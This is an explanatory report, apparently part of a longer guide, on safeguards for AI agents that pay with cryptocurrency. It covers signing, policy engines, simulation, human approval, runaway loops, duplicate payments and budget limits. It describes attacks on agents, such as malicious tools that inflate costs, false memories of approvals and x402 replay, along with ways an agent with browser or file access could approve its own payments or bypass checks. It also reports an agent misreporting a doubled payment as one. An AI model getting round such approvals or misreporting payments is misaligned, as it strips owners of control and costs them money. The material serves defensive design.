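A signed transaction that was never broadcast can cause an accident long after it was signed. Suppose the agent signs the 20-dollar payment to Dana, the broadcast fails because a server is down, and the software writes the signed transaction to an error log. The user pays Dana from another account. A month later, an engineer clearing up failed jobs resubmits everything in the log, and Dana gets another 20 dollars. A thief who found the log couldn't redirect the money, because changing the recipient would invalidate the signature, but could choose when to broadcast the payment.

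*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents' payments, counts an amount as spent once the signature has left the signer, even if nobody has broadcast the transaction, because the agent still could. Software should keep signed transactions out of logs and the model's context.

### Replacing a transaction or waiting for it to expire

Ethereum has no command for cancelling a payment. According to Nethereum's *Transaction Replacement*, the "cancel" and "speed up" buttons in wallets both send a new transaction with the original's nonce and a higher fee. A speed-up repeats the payment, while a cancellation sends zero ether, usually to the sender's own address. Blocknative's *Ethereum Speed Up Transactions* describes both as conventions that aren't part of any standard, and says the new fee per unit of computation must be at least 10% higher.

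Raising the fee by the minimum may not be enough to replace a pending transaction. Current Ethereum transactions include both a maximum fee and a tip, and the common software requires a replacement to raise both. In 2022, a user called stucknonce asked a programmers' forum about a transaction that had been pending for a week. Doubling and tripling the fees had failed, and the replacement went through only after the user raised everything tenfold.

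An agent can't cancel or replace a transaction once it is in a block. In *Canceling transactions*, a thread on a developers' forum, a programmer tried to cancel a payment and got the error "nonce too low", which means the account has already used that transaction number. An agent could mistake this for a temporary fault. If it was trying to speed up a payment and resends it with the next nonce, it pays the recipient twice. The software should check whether the original transaction went through before sending anything else.

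A person usually can't find the transaction, open a wallet and sign a replacement within Ethereum's twelve-second block time, let alone Base's two seconds, so the owner shouldn't count on replacement as a safeguard.

An ordinary signed Ethereum transaction has no expiry date. Computers on the network may eventually drop it from their pools, but anyone with a copy can submit it again until the account uses its nonce for something else. The owner can invalidate the copy in the error log by sending a cancellation with the same nonce. If the account's next nonce is 7 and the copy has nonce 12, nobody can execute the copy until the account has made five more transactions, so the owner has to keep track of it until then.

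Other formats do expire. A normal Solana transaction refers to a recent block and expires after a minute or two, although Solana has a special kind that doesn't expire. The USDC authorisations that x402 uses carry a deadline, as permits usually do, and the signer can refuse to sign one with a deadline more than a few minutes ahead.

### Who should sign

An agent that signs its own transactions can pay at any hour without waiting for anyone, which it needs to do if it buys services from other agents. This is also the usual arrangement. Delaroche (2025), in *Using MCP with Web3*, a guide for Google Cloud, notes that most cryptocurrency MCP servers work only if the user configures them with a private key. He expects most people to use a version in which a company hosts the agent and keeps its key, and the user sends the agent a limited sum. The user then depends on the agent's competence and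 on the host's honesty and security.

Delaroche recommends running such an agent on one's own computer only for testing. If the user asks it to swap $500 for UNI, the token of the Uniswap exchange, it might sell UNI instead, buy the wrong token or accept a bad price.

He prefers what he calls the transaction-crafter model for most purposes. The agent prepares an unsigned transaction, and the user's own wallet displays it for the user to sign or refuse. A hijacked agent can propose a theft but can't carry it out. The change is also easy for developers, since a server that can prepare and sign a transaction can leave out the signing. For an occasional invoice like Dana's, this is probably the best arrangement.

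However, the user has to be available for every payment and understand what the wallet shows. Delaroche says the wallet's pop-up shows "exactly what you are about to do", but many wallets show less than that.

With a separate signer, the agent submits its draft to a policy engine, ordinary software that applies fixed rules, and the signer signs only what the engine approves. Algithami proposes a standard record of the engine's decision that the signer can verify, so that an agent can't go straight to the signer and claim to have permission. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends enforcing hard limits, such as caps, permitted tokens and time windows, as close to the wallet as possible, where a hijacked agent can't ignore them. The recipient can also check the transaction. Fortune (2026) describes a scheme in which a retailer compares the purchase with the user's signed authorisation at checkout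 and stops it if the user has forbidden buying, even when the agent has wider access to the account.

When the engine's rules don't permit a payment, *AESP* sends it to a person for review. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that a product called ClawPay also queues over-limit payments for review instead of rejecting them. Queuing payments lets work continue, but the queue will fill up if the limit is low.

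Rules can also combine in ways the owner didn't expect. *AESP* runs eight checks for each policy, including a maximum payment and a minimum remaining balance, and approves a payment if any one policy allows it. Suppose one policy lets the agent pay Dana up to 100 USDC and another lets it pay any listed supplier up to 500 USDC. If Dana is on the list, the agent can pay her 500 USDC despite the stricter policy. To lower that limit, the owner has to change the broader policy. *AESP* does require a person's authorisation, up to a biometric check, for any change that widens an agent's permissions.

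A separate signer suits an agent that makes regular payments, with the user signing the exceptions. Writing the signer's rules and keeping them current takes work. Letting the agent sign freely is defensible only for a wallet with a small balance that the owner can afford to lose.

### Six checks before the signature

The policy engine should start with the checks that are quick and certain, and leave the ones that take time or people until last.

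| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network identifier | A "test" on the live network; a payment on Ethereum to someone who expects it on Base | A wrong recipient, token or amount on the right network |
| Recipient allowlist | An invented address; a stranger's address from a malicious invoice | The wrong Dana, if both are on the list; an approved contract whose owner has changed it |
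| Amount in tokens and currency | Misplaced decimals; 20 ether instead of 20 dollars | A wrong amount that looks normal |
| Simulation of balance changes | Hidden transfers; fees that a token deducts | A mistaken payment that works as designed; changes after the simulation |
| Delay for large sums | Errors that somebody notices in time | Errors that nobody looks for; a large payment split into small ones |
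| Second approver | One person's slip or stolen login | Errors in information that both approvers rely on |

Each Ethereum-style network has an identifying number called the chain ID. A transaction's signature normally covers this number, so a transaction signed for a test network is invalid on the live one. The signer should check that the chain ID matches the network the owner chose for the task, because wallets often don't warn users about a mismatch. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested 39 browser extensions for cryptocurrency wallets and found that 29 gave no warning when a message named a different network or website from the one in use. Of these, 26 displayed the raw data and three left out important fields such as the chain ID.

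An allowlist has a large advantage over a list of known bad addresses because it doesn't require knowing which addresses belong to thieves. *WalletProbe* tried to send money to known phishing addresses, and 29 of the 39 wallet extensions it tested gave no warning. Three of the other ten recognised every address, but the remaining seven recognised fewer than 9% on average. The owner should list token contracts as well as recipients, because *WalletProbe* also found 210,307 tokens from 2024 whose names matched those of widely traded tokens.

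An attacker will next try to get their own address onto the allowlist. Anyone who receives a message giving a new address for Dana should therefore confirm it through contact details already on file, as the bookkeeper did. The allowlist entry should contain the address itself rather than a name that software looks up later. In the *WalletProbe* test, all six extensions that could turn Ethereum names into addresses looked the names up on Ethereum even when the user was on another network, where somebody else might control the same address.

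To calculate the amount, the engine should read the number of decimal places from the token's contract and take the price from a source the agent can't influence. It can then show both figures, such as 20 USDC and 20 dollars. Separate limits on the number of tokens and their dollar value protect against different errors. A limit of 100 tokens would allow a payment of 20 ether, worth 40,000 dollars. A limit of 100 dollars would normally stop that payment, but not if a faulty price feed listed ether at 2 dollars instead of 2,000. Even a generous dollar limit would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift at any of the reported prices.

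A simulation of Dana's payment should show 20 USDC leaving the user's wallet, 20 USDC arriving in hers, and a small fee. Simulation is most useful when a website misdescribes a transaction, because the result is based on the transaction itself. The *Web3 Transaction Simulation White Paper*, from the wallet company Zengo, cites the theft of $120 million from users of BadgerDAO, an investment service, after attackers altered its website. A simulation still relies on a computer to report current balances. A malicious provider could lie about them, so *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, proposes verifying them cryptographically.

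A delay gives people time to notice a mistake, so it works only if someone receives an alert and can cancel the transaction. The delay should come before signing, because somebody could submit a signed transaction from the queue early. The engine must simulate the transaction again after the delay, since the ledger may have changed. An agent can also avoid a threshold by making several smaller payments, which only a cap on total spending over a set period will catch.

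A second approver helps most when they have different information from the first. If each misses 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If both read the same incorrect summary written by the agent, the second approver adds almost no protection. The second approver should check the invoice or phone the supplier, and log in separately.

### When the ledger changes after the check

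A simulation describes the ledger at one moment, but the transaction executes later, and the ledger is constantly changing. Software engineers have long known about this gap between checking and acting. *TxT* (2023), which proposed a way for blockchain users to preview and confirm transactions, attributes the difficulty of reliable confirmation to it. Persson (2024), in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, adds that a contract may behave differently in a simulation than on the real network, or depend on randomness.

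Thieves have exploited the delay between simulating a transaction and executing it. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a user who lost 143.45 ether, about $460,895, on a phishing site. The wallet's simulation showed the user receiving a tiny sum. The site then changed the contract, and about 30 seconds later the user signed the transaction, which emptied the wallet. Simulating again just before signing would have revealed the change, but the wallet could not have caught a change made just after signing.

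Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, tested a defence that still works after the transaction is signed. A program simulates the transaction and checks the result against the owner's rules. From this it derives limits on what the transaction may do. The owner's smart-contract wallet then carries out the transaction and checks those limits in one indivisible step. If the transaction breaks any limit, the wallet undoes everything except the network fee.

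Suppose the agent swaps 1,000 USDC for ether at $2,500 each and the simulation shows a return of 0.4 ether. With the 1% tolerance that Ghosh used, the wallet must receive at least 0.396 ether and pay no more than 1,000 USDC. For a payment, the limit can apply to the amount the recipient receives. In one set of attacks, a token's owner raised its transfer fee after the check, so the wallet sent the right amount but the recipient received only 10–70% of it. A limit on the recipient's balance stopped every one of these attacks, which a limit on the wallet's own balance couldn't detect.

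Ghosh ran the defences on 140 harmful and 120 harmless scenarios. In 50 of the harmful ones, the ledger changed after the check.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios completed | Changes after the check prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | 10 of 50 |
| Simulation and rules before signing | 57.9% | 97.5% | 0 of 50 |
| The same, with limits that the wallet enforces | 93.6% | 97.5% | 50 of 50 |

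He wrote both the scenarios and the defence, and says the percentages don't predict performance against real attacks. The pattern in the last column is more reliable than the numbers, because a check that ends before the signature can't respond to later changes. He didn't measure how often such changes affect real transactions. The risk is small for a plain USDC payment, since the transfer doesn't depend on market prices or a stranger's contract. It is much larger for swaps and for contracts that somebody can alter.

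The nine attacks that succeeded against the full defence were strings of swaps that each lost about 1.8%, which the rules allowed as an ordinary trading cost. A budget of $5,000 per session limited the total loss. Ghosh's rules allow a loss of 3% of the amount traded plus $25, which suits his test wallet of about $1.85 million. With the same settings on a $200 wallet, an agent could swap $20 for nothing ten times without breaking a rule. The defence also requires extra computation, which costs about a dollar per transaction on Ethereum in one of his examples, and it doesn't cover permits.

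Some developers use a second model to approve transactions. Ghosh tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on a subset of the scenarios, and it prevented 58.3% of the attacks whether or not it saw a simulation. The simulation helped it recognise a fake exchange but misled it about a contract that the attacker altered later. It approved that attack in two of five cases without the simulation and in all five with it. Five cases are very few, but people could easily make the same mistake, because a simulation that shows no problems is reassuring.

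### How many errors a person catches

Suppose an agent proposes 200 payments a day and two of them (1%) are wrong. If the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, one gets through every five days. If the reviewer catches half, one gets through every day. Spending a minute on each proposal would take the reviewer three hours and twenty minutes a day.

The best recent measurement suggests that people who approve requests all day catch fewer than half of the errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before acting. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the payment reviewer caught 13.6% of errors, they would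 miss about 12 a week.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, and the testers were reviewing commands in somebody else's test environment, with none of their own money at stake. A bookkeeper who sees only payments might do much better. But the decline within a session is hard to explain except as fatigue or habit. Real users approve 97% of such requests, though most of those are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't make people behave safely, but points out that Anthropic's automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

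Attention doesn't help if the reviewer can't understand the request. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. Before signing, 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but they rarely looked at the network or the expiry time. In a later experiment with simulated requests, 36.5% of those who saw a standard wallet screen approved an unlimited token allowance and 32.7% approved a phishing request.

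Other participants saw the same requests with a plain-language explanation and a risk warning. Fewer of them approved the allowance (9.8%) and the phishing request (17.7%). They also approved more of the harmless requests, with 86.3% signing an ordinary website login, compared with 61.5% of those who saw the standard screen, so the explanation improved their judgement and didn't just make them cautious. Qin and Duan report 64 people in each group, but no whole number of people out of 64 gives 36.5%, and some of their statistics imply 103 participants in total. These discrepancies make the size of the effect uncertain, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

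The screen can also mislead people who do read it. Wallets that don't simulate a transaction may show only the name of the function it calls, and the function's author can choose any name. *WalletProbe* linked contracts with deceptive names such as "ClaimRewards" to 36,019 transactions and losses of more than $15.5 million. An approval screen should instead describe the transaction's effect in a sentence, such as "Dana Reyes receives 20 USDC (20 dollars) on Base". Software should build that sentence from the transaction itself, because a description written by the agent may not match the transaction being approved.

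People also need fewer requests to review, which means the owner accepts more small losses in exchange for far fewer large ones. Suppose the policy engine passes 190 of the 200 daily payments because they go to approved recipients and are for 20 dollars or less, and a person reviews the other ten. At the same 1% error rate, 1.9 of the small payments would be wrong each day, costing up to 38 dollars. The ten large payments would include one error every ten days, and a reviewer who had time to catch 90% of errors would miss one every hundred days.

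People may also pay more attention when they approve a whole plan than when they approve each step. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that its agent proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, so the figures don't prove that people review plans more safely.

### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

Approval protects the owner only if the agent can't supply it. No tool, login or file available to the agent should let it approve a payment or make one look approved. Telling the model to ask first isn't enough, as Patlan and colleagues showed by planting false memories of past approvals.

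Circle's *Building Secure AI Tools for Blockchain* (2025) also objects to relying on prompts and puts the check in code. In its experimental toolkit, the payment function checks for approval from a separate component each time the agent calls it. The user can approve a list of actions in advance, and the component then allows only those actions, in that order, each after the previous one has succeeded. This would stop a confused model from changing the recipient. It would be weaker against an agent that can edit files or run its own code on the same machine, which might alter or bypass the component.

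Base's *Approval Mode* moves the approval decision further from the agent. When the agent asks to send or sign something, Base's MCP server returns a link and a request number. The user opens the link and approves the action in their own account, while the agent can only check whether the request has gone through.

Approval through a link fails if the agent controls a browser in which the user is already logged in, because the agent can open the link and press the button. Approval by email fails if the agent can read the mailbox, and a code sent by text message fails if the messages also appear on the agent's computer. Approving on a separate phone or hardware wallet avoids these problems if the device shows the recipient and the amount. A reviewer can test the approval step by listing every tool and login the agent has and trying to approve a small payment using only those.

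## Stopping repeated requests and payments

A payment with the right recipient and amount can still be a mistake if the agent has already made it. Checks that examine one payment at a time miss these duplicates, and so may a person who approves a familiar-looking request without remembering the last one.

### How loops start

An agent's software calls the model again after every tool result, so repetition is normal. It becomes dangerous when only the model can end the run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "infinite agentic loop" for a cycle of model calls, tool calls or messages between agents that has no effective limit.

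Many loops start with a retry after an unclear error. An "insufficient funds" error indicates to the model that trying again won't help, but "Request failed" doesn't give the cause or show whether the payment went out. Hou and colleagues found a loop of this kind in a sample assistant from NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the software adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, with no maximum number of attempts. Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If the network library, the payment tool and the agent's software each try three times, one request can go out 27 times.

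An agent may also have a goal with no stopping rule. If told to "find the best price for this data," it could keep requesting quotes indefinitely, because there could always be a cheaper seller, and each quote may cost a few cents. The instruction "get five quotes and choose the cheapest" limits it to five requests.

Two agents can get stuck replying to each other. For example, a buyer's agent thanks a seller's agent, the seller's agent asks whether it can help with anything else, and the buyer's agent politely replies. Each reply is reasonable, and neither agent's software treats the exchange as a loop. If the seller charges per message, the buyer pays for every one of these pleasantries.

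Polling, or checking repeatedly whether something has happened, wastes money more slowly. Suppose an agent calls the model every five seconds to check whether a payment on Ethereum has reached finality. Finality takes about 15 minutes, so the agent makes about 180 model calls, nearly all of them useless. An ordinary program can instead wait for a notification and then call the model once. The program also needs a deadline for the wait, because notifications sometimes get lost.

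### What a loop costs

An agent stuck in a loop can run up a bill for model usage, buy too much from paid services, or send the same payment twice. A limit on one of these often doesn't limit the others.

Model providers charge by the token, which here means a fragment of text and has nothing to do with cryptocurrency. The bill grows faster than the number of steps if the software resends the whole conversation each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total for *N* calls as:

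total input = *N* × starting prompt + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × tokens added per step

If an agent takes 500 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, and resends all the earlier text at every step, the resent text totals 249.5 million tokens, although the conversation contains only about a million by the end. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per million tokens, resending it would cost about 500 dollars, and twice as many steps would cost about four times as much. The real bill would probably be lower, because many providers charge less for repeated text and many agents shorten long conversations.

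A malicious tool can cause this growth on purpose by returning long results and asking for another call. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal one. Deleting old results would cut the cost, but agents then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on those results. When the results were compressed instead, agents completed 10 or 11, depending on the model provider.

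An agent that repeats a 2-dollar payment for a service every 5 seconds makes 5,760 payments in eight hours and spends 11,520 dollars, if its wallet holds that much. If the seller delivered everything the agent ordered, it has little reason to give a refund.

When an agent pays the same invoice twice, the owner gets nothing for the second payment. One repeat is enough to cause the loss, so a limit on the number of steps is unlikely to prevent it. But the duplicate payment may be easier to recover, because the recipient is often a known business that can see the error in its accounts.

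### How a timeout leads to a second payment

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Dana's invoice 118 for 20 USDC on Base. The payment tool signs a transaction with nonce 7 and broadcasts it. The network accepts the transaction, but the connection drops before the reply arrives, so the tool returns "request timed out". Two seconds later, the payment enters a block.

The model receives only the error and calls the payment tool again. The tool looks up the account's next unused nonce, which is now 8, and signs and broadcasts a new transaction. Dana receives 40 dollars, but the agent reports one successful payment of 20 dollars.

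The nonce didn't prevent this because it identifies a transaction, not a debt, and the network has no record of invoice 118. If the tool had resent the original signed transaction, Dana could have received the money only once.

An idempotency key is an identifier for the payment the user wants, however many times the agent requests it. In this case it could combine the user's account, Dana's name and the invoice number. A payment service with such keys works like this:

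1. Before signing, the service looks for the key in its records.
2. If the key is new, the service saves it with the recipient and amount. It then signs the transaction and stores it securely before broadcasting it.
3. If the key already exists, the service signs nothing new. It returns the status of the original payment, and can broadcast the original transaction again if the network never received it.
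4. If the key exists with a different recipient or amount, the service stops and alerts a person.

When the agent calls again with the same key, the service finds the first payment in a block and reports success instead of sending Dana another 20 dollars.

The software should build each payment's idempotency key from the invoice, because a model might generate a new key when it retries. A key made only from the recipient and amount would block a legitimate payment of the same amount to the same recipient next month. The service also has to look up and save the key in one indivisible step. Otherwise, it could find no saved key for either of two simultaneous requests and pay both.

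The record of a request must last until that request can no longer be retried. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) proves a similar result for sellers. If a server records each payment's identity before delivering anything, and keeps that record for longer than it accepts the payment as recent, nobody can use the same payment to get a second delivery.

An idempotency key won't catch a duplicate invoice with a new number. To catch one, the owner needs a rule that requires a person to review a second payment of the same amount to the same recipient if it's made within a few days of the first.

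### What is known about runaway agents

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and April 2026. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "budget", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. The other 47 reports he kept were 28 gaps that the projects' maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and five borderline cases.

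A second person labelled the reports independently and mostly agreed with the original labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement about causes was much lower, at 0.44, so the ranking of retry loops as the largest group, with 27 of the 110 reports, is tentative. Khan also acknowledges that readers can't recover the figure of 63 just by filtering the published data.

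The largest reported loss was about $2,150, and one Claude Code user reported spending $235 in four days. The catalogue covers the cost of running agents, so it offers little direct evidence about payments from wallets.

Hou and colleagues wrote a program that traces each loop in an agent's code, before the code runs, and checks for a limit that would stop it. Capping an inner agent's turns, for example, isn't enough if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent. In 6,549 Python projects that use any of eight common agent frameworks, the program found 340 possible unlimited loops, a language model narrowed them down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 in 47 projects. These included 17 retry loops, 16 loops of tool calls and 14 conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

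The 47 projects, 0.7% of the sample, contain code that could loop. That percentage isn't the chance that an agent will run out of control, since some of those loops may almost never happen. The scan also missed at least seven cases, which two other methods found. When the researchers repeated the process, the language model kept only 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. The program can't detect an agent that stays within its limits while making no progress.

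Khan's overruns did happen, but they don't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly because their users had reported such problems. In a separate check of 20 popular projects, chosen without searching for budget problems, 12 had at least one relevant report. That doesn't give a frequency either, because a project with many users will eventually collect reports of many kinds of fault. Estimating the frequency would require the number of sessions that ran normally, which neither study has.

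Many articles repeat a story about agents that got stuck in a loop and ran up a $47,000 bill. The story appears to come from a single account that nobody has independently confirmed. It could be true, but the amount is more than twenty times the largest loss in Khan's catalogue.

### Duplicate deliveries and overdrawn allowances in x402

The x402 protocol combines a web request, which can finish in milliseconds, with a blockchain payment, which takes longer. A purchase has five steps:

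1. The agent requests something, and the server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
2. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
3. The facilitator checks the signature and the agent's balance for the server.
4. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain.
5. The server delivers what the agent bought.

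Some servers save time by delivering after step 3, before the payment settles. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the resulting problems, which Li and colleagues also studied. The failures are easiest to compare by the property each one violates.

| Property that should hold | How it failed | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| One authorisation buys one delivery | Several requests with the same authorisation passed the check before the payment settled | Seller |
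| The allowance covers everything delivered | Several requests passed a check against the same unspent allowance | Seller |
| A payment brings a delivery | Somebody else submitted the authorisation first, and the server treated the payment as failed | Buyer |
| An authorisation pays for one particular item | The buyer used it for a different item at the same price | Usually the seller |

Ling and colleagues tested duplicate delivery using Coinbase's facilitator and a shop they had set up. In each of 50 rounds, they sent 20 requests at once with the same authorisation. In 6% of rounds, the shop delivered twice but collected only one payment, because it had already delivered when the blockchain rejected the second settlement. Li and colleagues obtained 248 deliveries for one payment in a live test. An idempotency record on the server would prevent both failures.

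Overdrawn allowances affect services that can't set a price in advance, such as a model priced by the length of its answer. In x402's "upto" scheme, the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller collects the actual cost afterwards. Ling and colleagues tested this on a service run by the company Thirdweb, with an allowance of 10,000 base units of USDC, or one cent. They sent 50 requests at once, and all passed because the allowance was still unspent. The service delivered answers worth 47,277 base units but collected only four payments, totalling 1,057, so almost 98% of the value went unpaid.

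The researchers attribute the 46 failures to the overdrawn allowance, but the four successful payments used only about a tenth of it. The service's limit of ten settlements per second may have contributed, since it caused 45 of 50 payments to fail in another of their tests. Either way, the service checked the allowance without reserving any of it.

The "upto" scheme can also cost the buyer money. Nothing in the authorisation makes each collection unique, so anyone who copies it can keep using it until the allowance runs out. Ling and colleagues calculate that a thief could make up to 99 extra one-cent calls with a one-dollar authorisation. The buyer can't lose more than that dollar, which is a good reason to keep the maximum low. The scheme is rare, accounting for only 39 listings (0.79%) in the registry they examined.

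An agent's owner should worry most about a payment that brings no delivery. Li and colleagues showed on a test network that someone who reads an authorisation in transit can submit it first. The facilitator's own attempt then fails, and the server replies "Payment Required" again. An agent that relies on this reply may sign another authorisation and pay twice. The same thing could happen without an attacker. Ling and colleagues note that a facilitator can stop waiting and report failure just before the payment goes through.

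An ordinary fixed-price authorisation can settle only once, so the agent's software can safely resend the original. It can also wait until the authorisation expires and then check the ledger. If the payment hasn't settled by then, it never will, and the agent can sign a new authorisation.

### Knight Capital and limits before execution

Runaway software caused large losses long before AI agents existed. The best precedent is Knight Capital, a US brokerage that lost more than $460 million in August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

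When Knight installed new code on its eight order-routing servers, a technician missed one. That server still had an obsolete function that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The function had once counted completed trades to determine when to stop, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. When 212 customer orders triggered it, the server kept sending orders for about 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the server never received this information. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and its eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

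Knight had several controls, but none stopped the unwanted positions from growing. The account where they accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight ended with net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. At the average pace, its positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff saw them growing, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A cap on the price of each order didn't apply to the 212 orders, and even if it had, it wouldn't have limited the number of trades.

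The US market access rule already required brokers to prevent this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set total. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size is abnormal, either individually or over a short period. The adopting release on GovInfo requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying most of the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

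The rule doesn't cover agents that pay invoices, but its design suits them well. The owner needs a limit on total spending that applies before each payment goes out and that the agent can't change. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its system with those entering it. An agent's owner can likewise compare payments with invoices.

### Why alerts and per-payment caps don't limit the total

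A cap on the size of each payment does not limit the number of payments. In the loop that spends 2 dollars every 5 seconds, all 5,760 payments would be under a 20-dollar cap.

An alert doesn't stop the agent, so the loss is the amount that triggers the alert plus whatever the agent spends before somebody stops it. This loop spends 24 dollars a minute. If the alert arrives at 100 dollars and the owner stops the agent half an hour later, the loss is 820 dollars. If the owner sleeps through the alert and stops the agent eight hours later, the loss is 11,620 dollars.

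A limit on the number of steps doesn't limit the cost, because steps differ in price. Khan tested several controls with a budget of about half a cent. Limits on steps or turns allowed overspending as high as 1,395% of the budget. Controls that added up the cost after each call did better but still let through one call too many.

Overspending can be larger when several agents share a budget. Suppose they have spent 95 of 100 dollars. If ten agents check the total at the same moment, each finds 5 dollars left and spends it, bringing the total to 145 dollars. Khan reproduced this kind of error and found overspending in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, but no overspending when the counter let only one agent check and deduct at a time.

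A reliable limit therefore deducts the money before the payment and returns it only if the payment has definitely failed. A timeout doesn't prove that, since the payment may still go through. The amount to reserve is known for an invoice, but the cost of a model call depends on the length of the reply. Khan's own tool therefore reserves a cautious estimate, by default four to six times the actual cost.

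If a limit of 40 dollars a day resets at midnight, an agent stuck in a loop can spend 80 dollars in a few minutes around midnight, and 280 dollars in a week if nobody notices. A rolling 24-hour limit keeps spending to 40 dollars in any 24-hour period, and an expiry date or a lifetime total caps how much the agent can spend over a longer time.

### Where to put the limits

An owner can place a limit in the prompt, the agent's code, the signer or the blockchain account.

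| Place | What the limit can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Some unnecessary spending, if the model keeps count | Miscounting, prompt injection and spending in other sessions |
| Agent's code | Ordinary loops, including loops of model calls | Cycles outside the limit, restarts that reset the count, and an agent that can edit the code |
| Signer | Payments over the total from any session that uses the key | Model bills, card payments and a thief with a copy of the key |
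| Blockchain account | Overspending even by a thief with the agent's key | Model bills, spending from other accounts and possibly some signed authorisations |

A prompt such as "Spend no more than 40 dollars today" helps the model plan. But the model has to add up its payments from the records in its context, and the software may have removed some of those records to save space.

Step limits, retry limits and timeouts naturally belong in the agent's code. Ready-made tools rarely include safeguards against runaway costs. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public MCP repositories and found a visible one in only 71, though agents using the other tools may have safeguards in their own software. For model usage, prepaid credit or a hard limit at the provider gives stronger protection than a limit in the agent's code. Khan recommends that owners who set only one limit set it at the provider, where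 the agent's code can't bypass it.

For payments, the signer's policy engine is usually the best place to enforce a limit on the total, because the signer can count payments from every session that uses the key. The signer should store the running total where a restart won't erase it, and refuse to sign if it can't read that total.

A smart-contract wallet with its own spending limit is worth the extra work for larger balances. The owner should check whether the limit covers signed authorisations, such as those used in x402. These let someone else collect the money, so a limit on transactions the wallet sends may not count them.

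Suppose a research agent normally spends 30 dollars a day, and its signer enforces a rolling limit of 40 dollars. The loop that spends 2 dollars every 5 seconds reaches that limit after 20 payments and stops in under two minutes. The owner loses at most 40 dollars that day instead of 11,520.

An automatic cut-off can act sooner by detecting a suspicious pattern. If the signer stops after three identical payments in a minute, the same loop costs 6 dollars. However, a research task that makes hundreds of three-cent purchases from one seller would also trigger that rule, so the threshold has to suit the job. The cut-off should stay in force until a person has found the cause, because an automatic restart would resume the loop.

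Hard limits sometimes stop useful work. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent on 24 tasks. It completed 13 with a fixed budget of 10 cents, and 22 when the software released more money as the work progressed. This was a small test with one model, but an owner can apply the same idea by approving a budget in instalments. Any temporary increase should expire automatically, or the limit will tend to rise over time.

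FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, suggests checking that hard blocks actually trigger. An agent's owner can do this on a test network:

- Cut the connection just after the tool broadcasts a payment, let the agent retry, and check that the recipient gets the money only once.
- Start several sessions at the same moment, with combined payments above the limit, and check that the signer refuses the excess.
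- Restart the agent and the signer halfway through the budget, and check that the signer still counts the earlier payments.

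## Recording who did what

After a wrong payment, the owner needs to know which agent made it, for whom, and why nothing stopped it. People use "untraceable" to mean two things. Inside an organisation, it means nobody can tell which agent, prompt or person caused the payment. Outside, it means the public ledger shows an address but not who or what controls it.

A company with good records can trace its own payments even if outsiders don't know who owns its payment address. Publishing the address tells outsiders who owns it, but the company may still be unable to work out which of its agents spent the money.

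### How an organisation loses track

When records don't show which agent acted, the most common cause is probably a shared API key, the password a program uses to identify itself to a service. The service cannot distinguish between agents that use the same key. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* points out that financial systems traditionally check whether an account had permission to act. Several agents with different permissions may now share one account, so a reviewer also has to establish which agent acted and on whose instructions.

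An agent may also act under a person's login. If it uses the bookkeeper's password, the log shows her name on payments she never saw. She can't prove she didn't make them, and she could blame the agent for one she did make. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that people are oversharing their credentials with agents, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has identified as an emerging problem.

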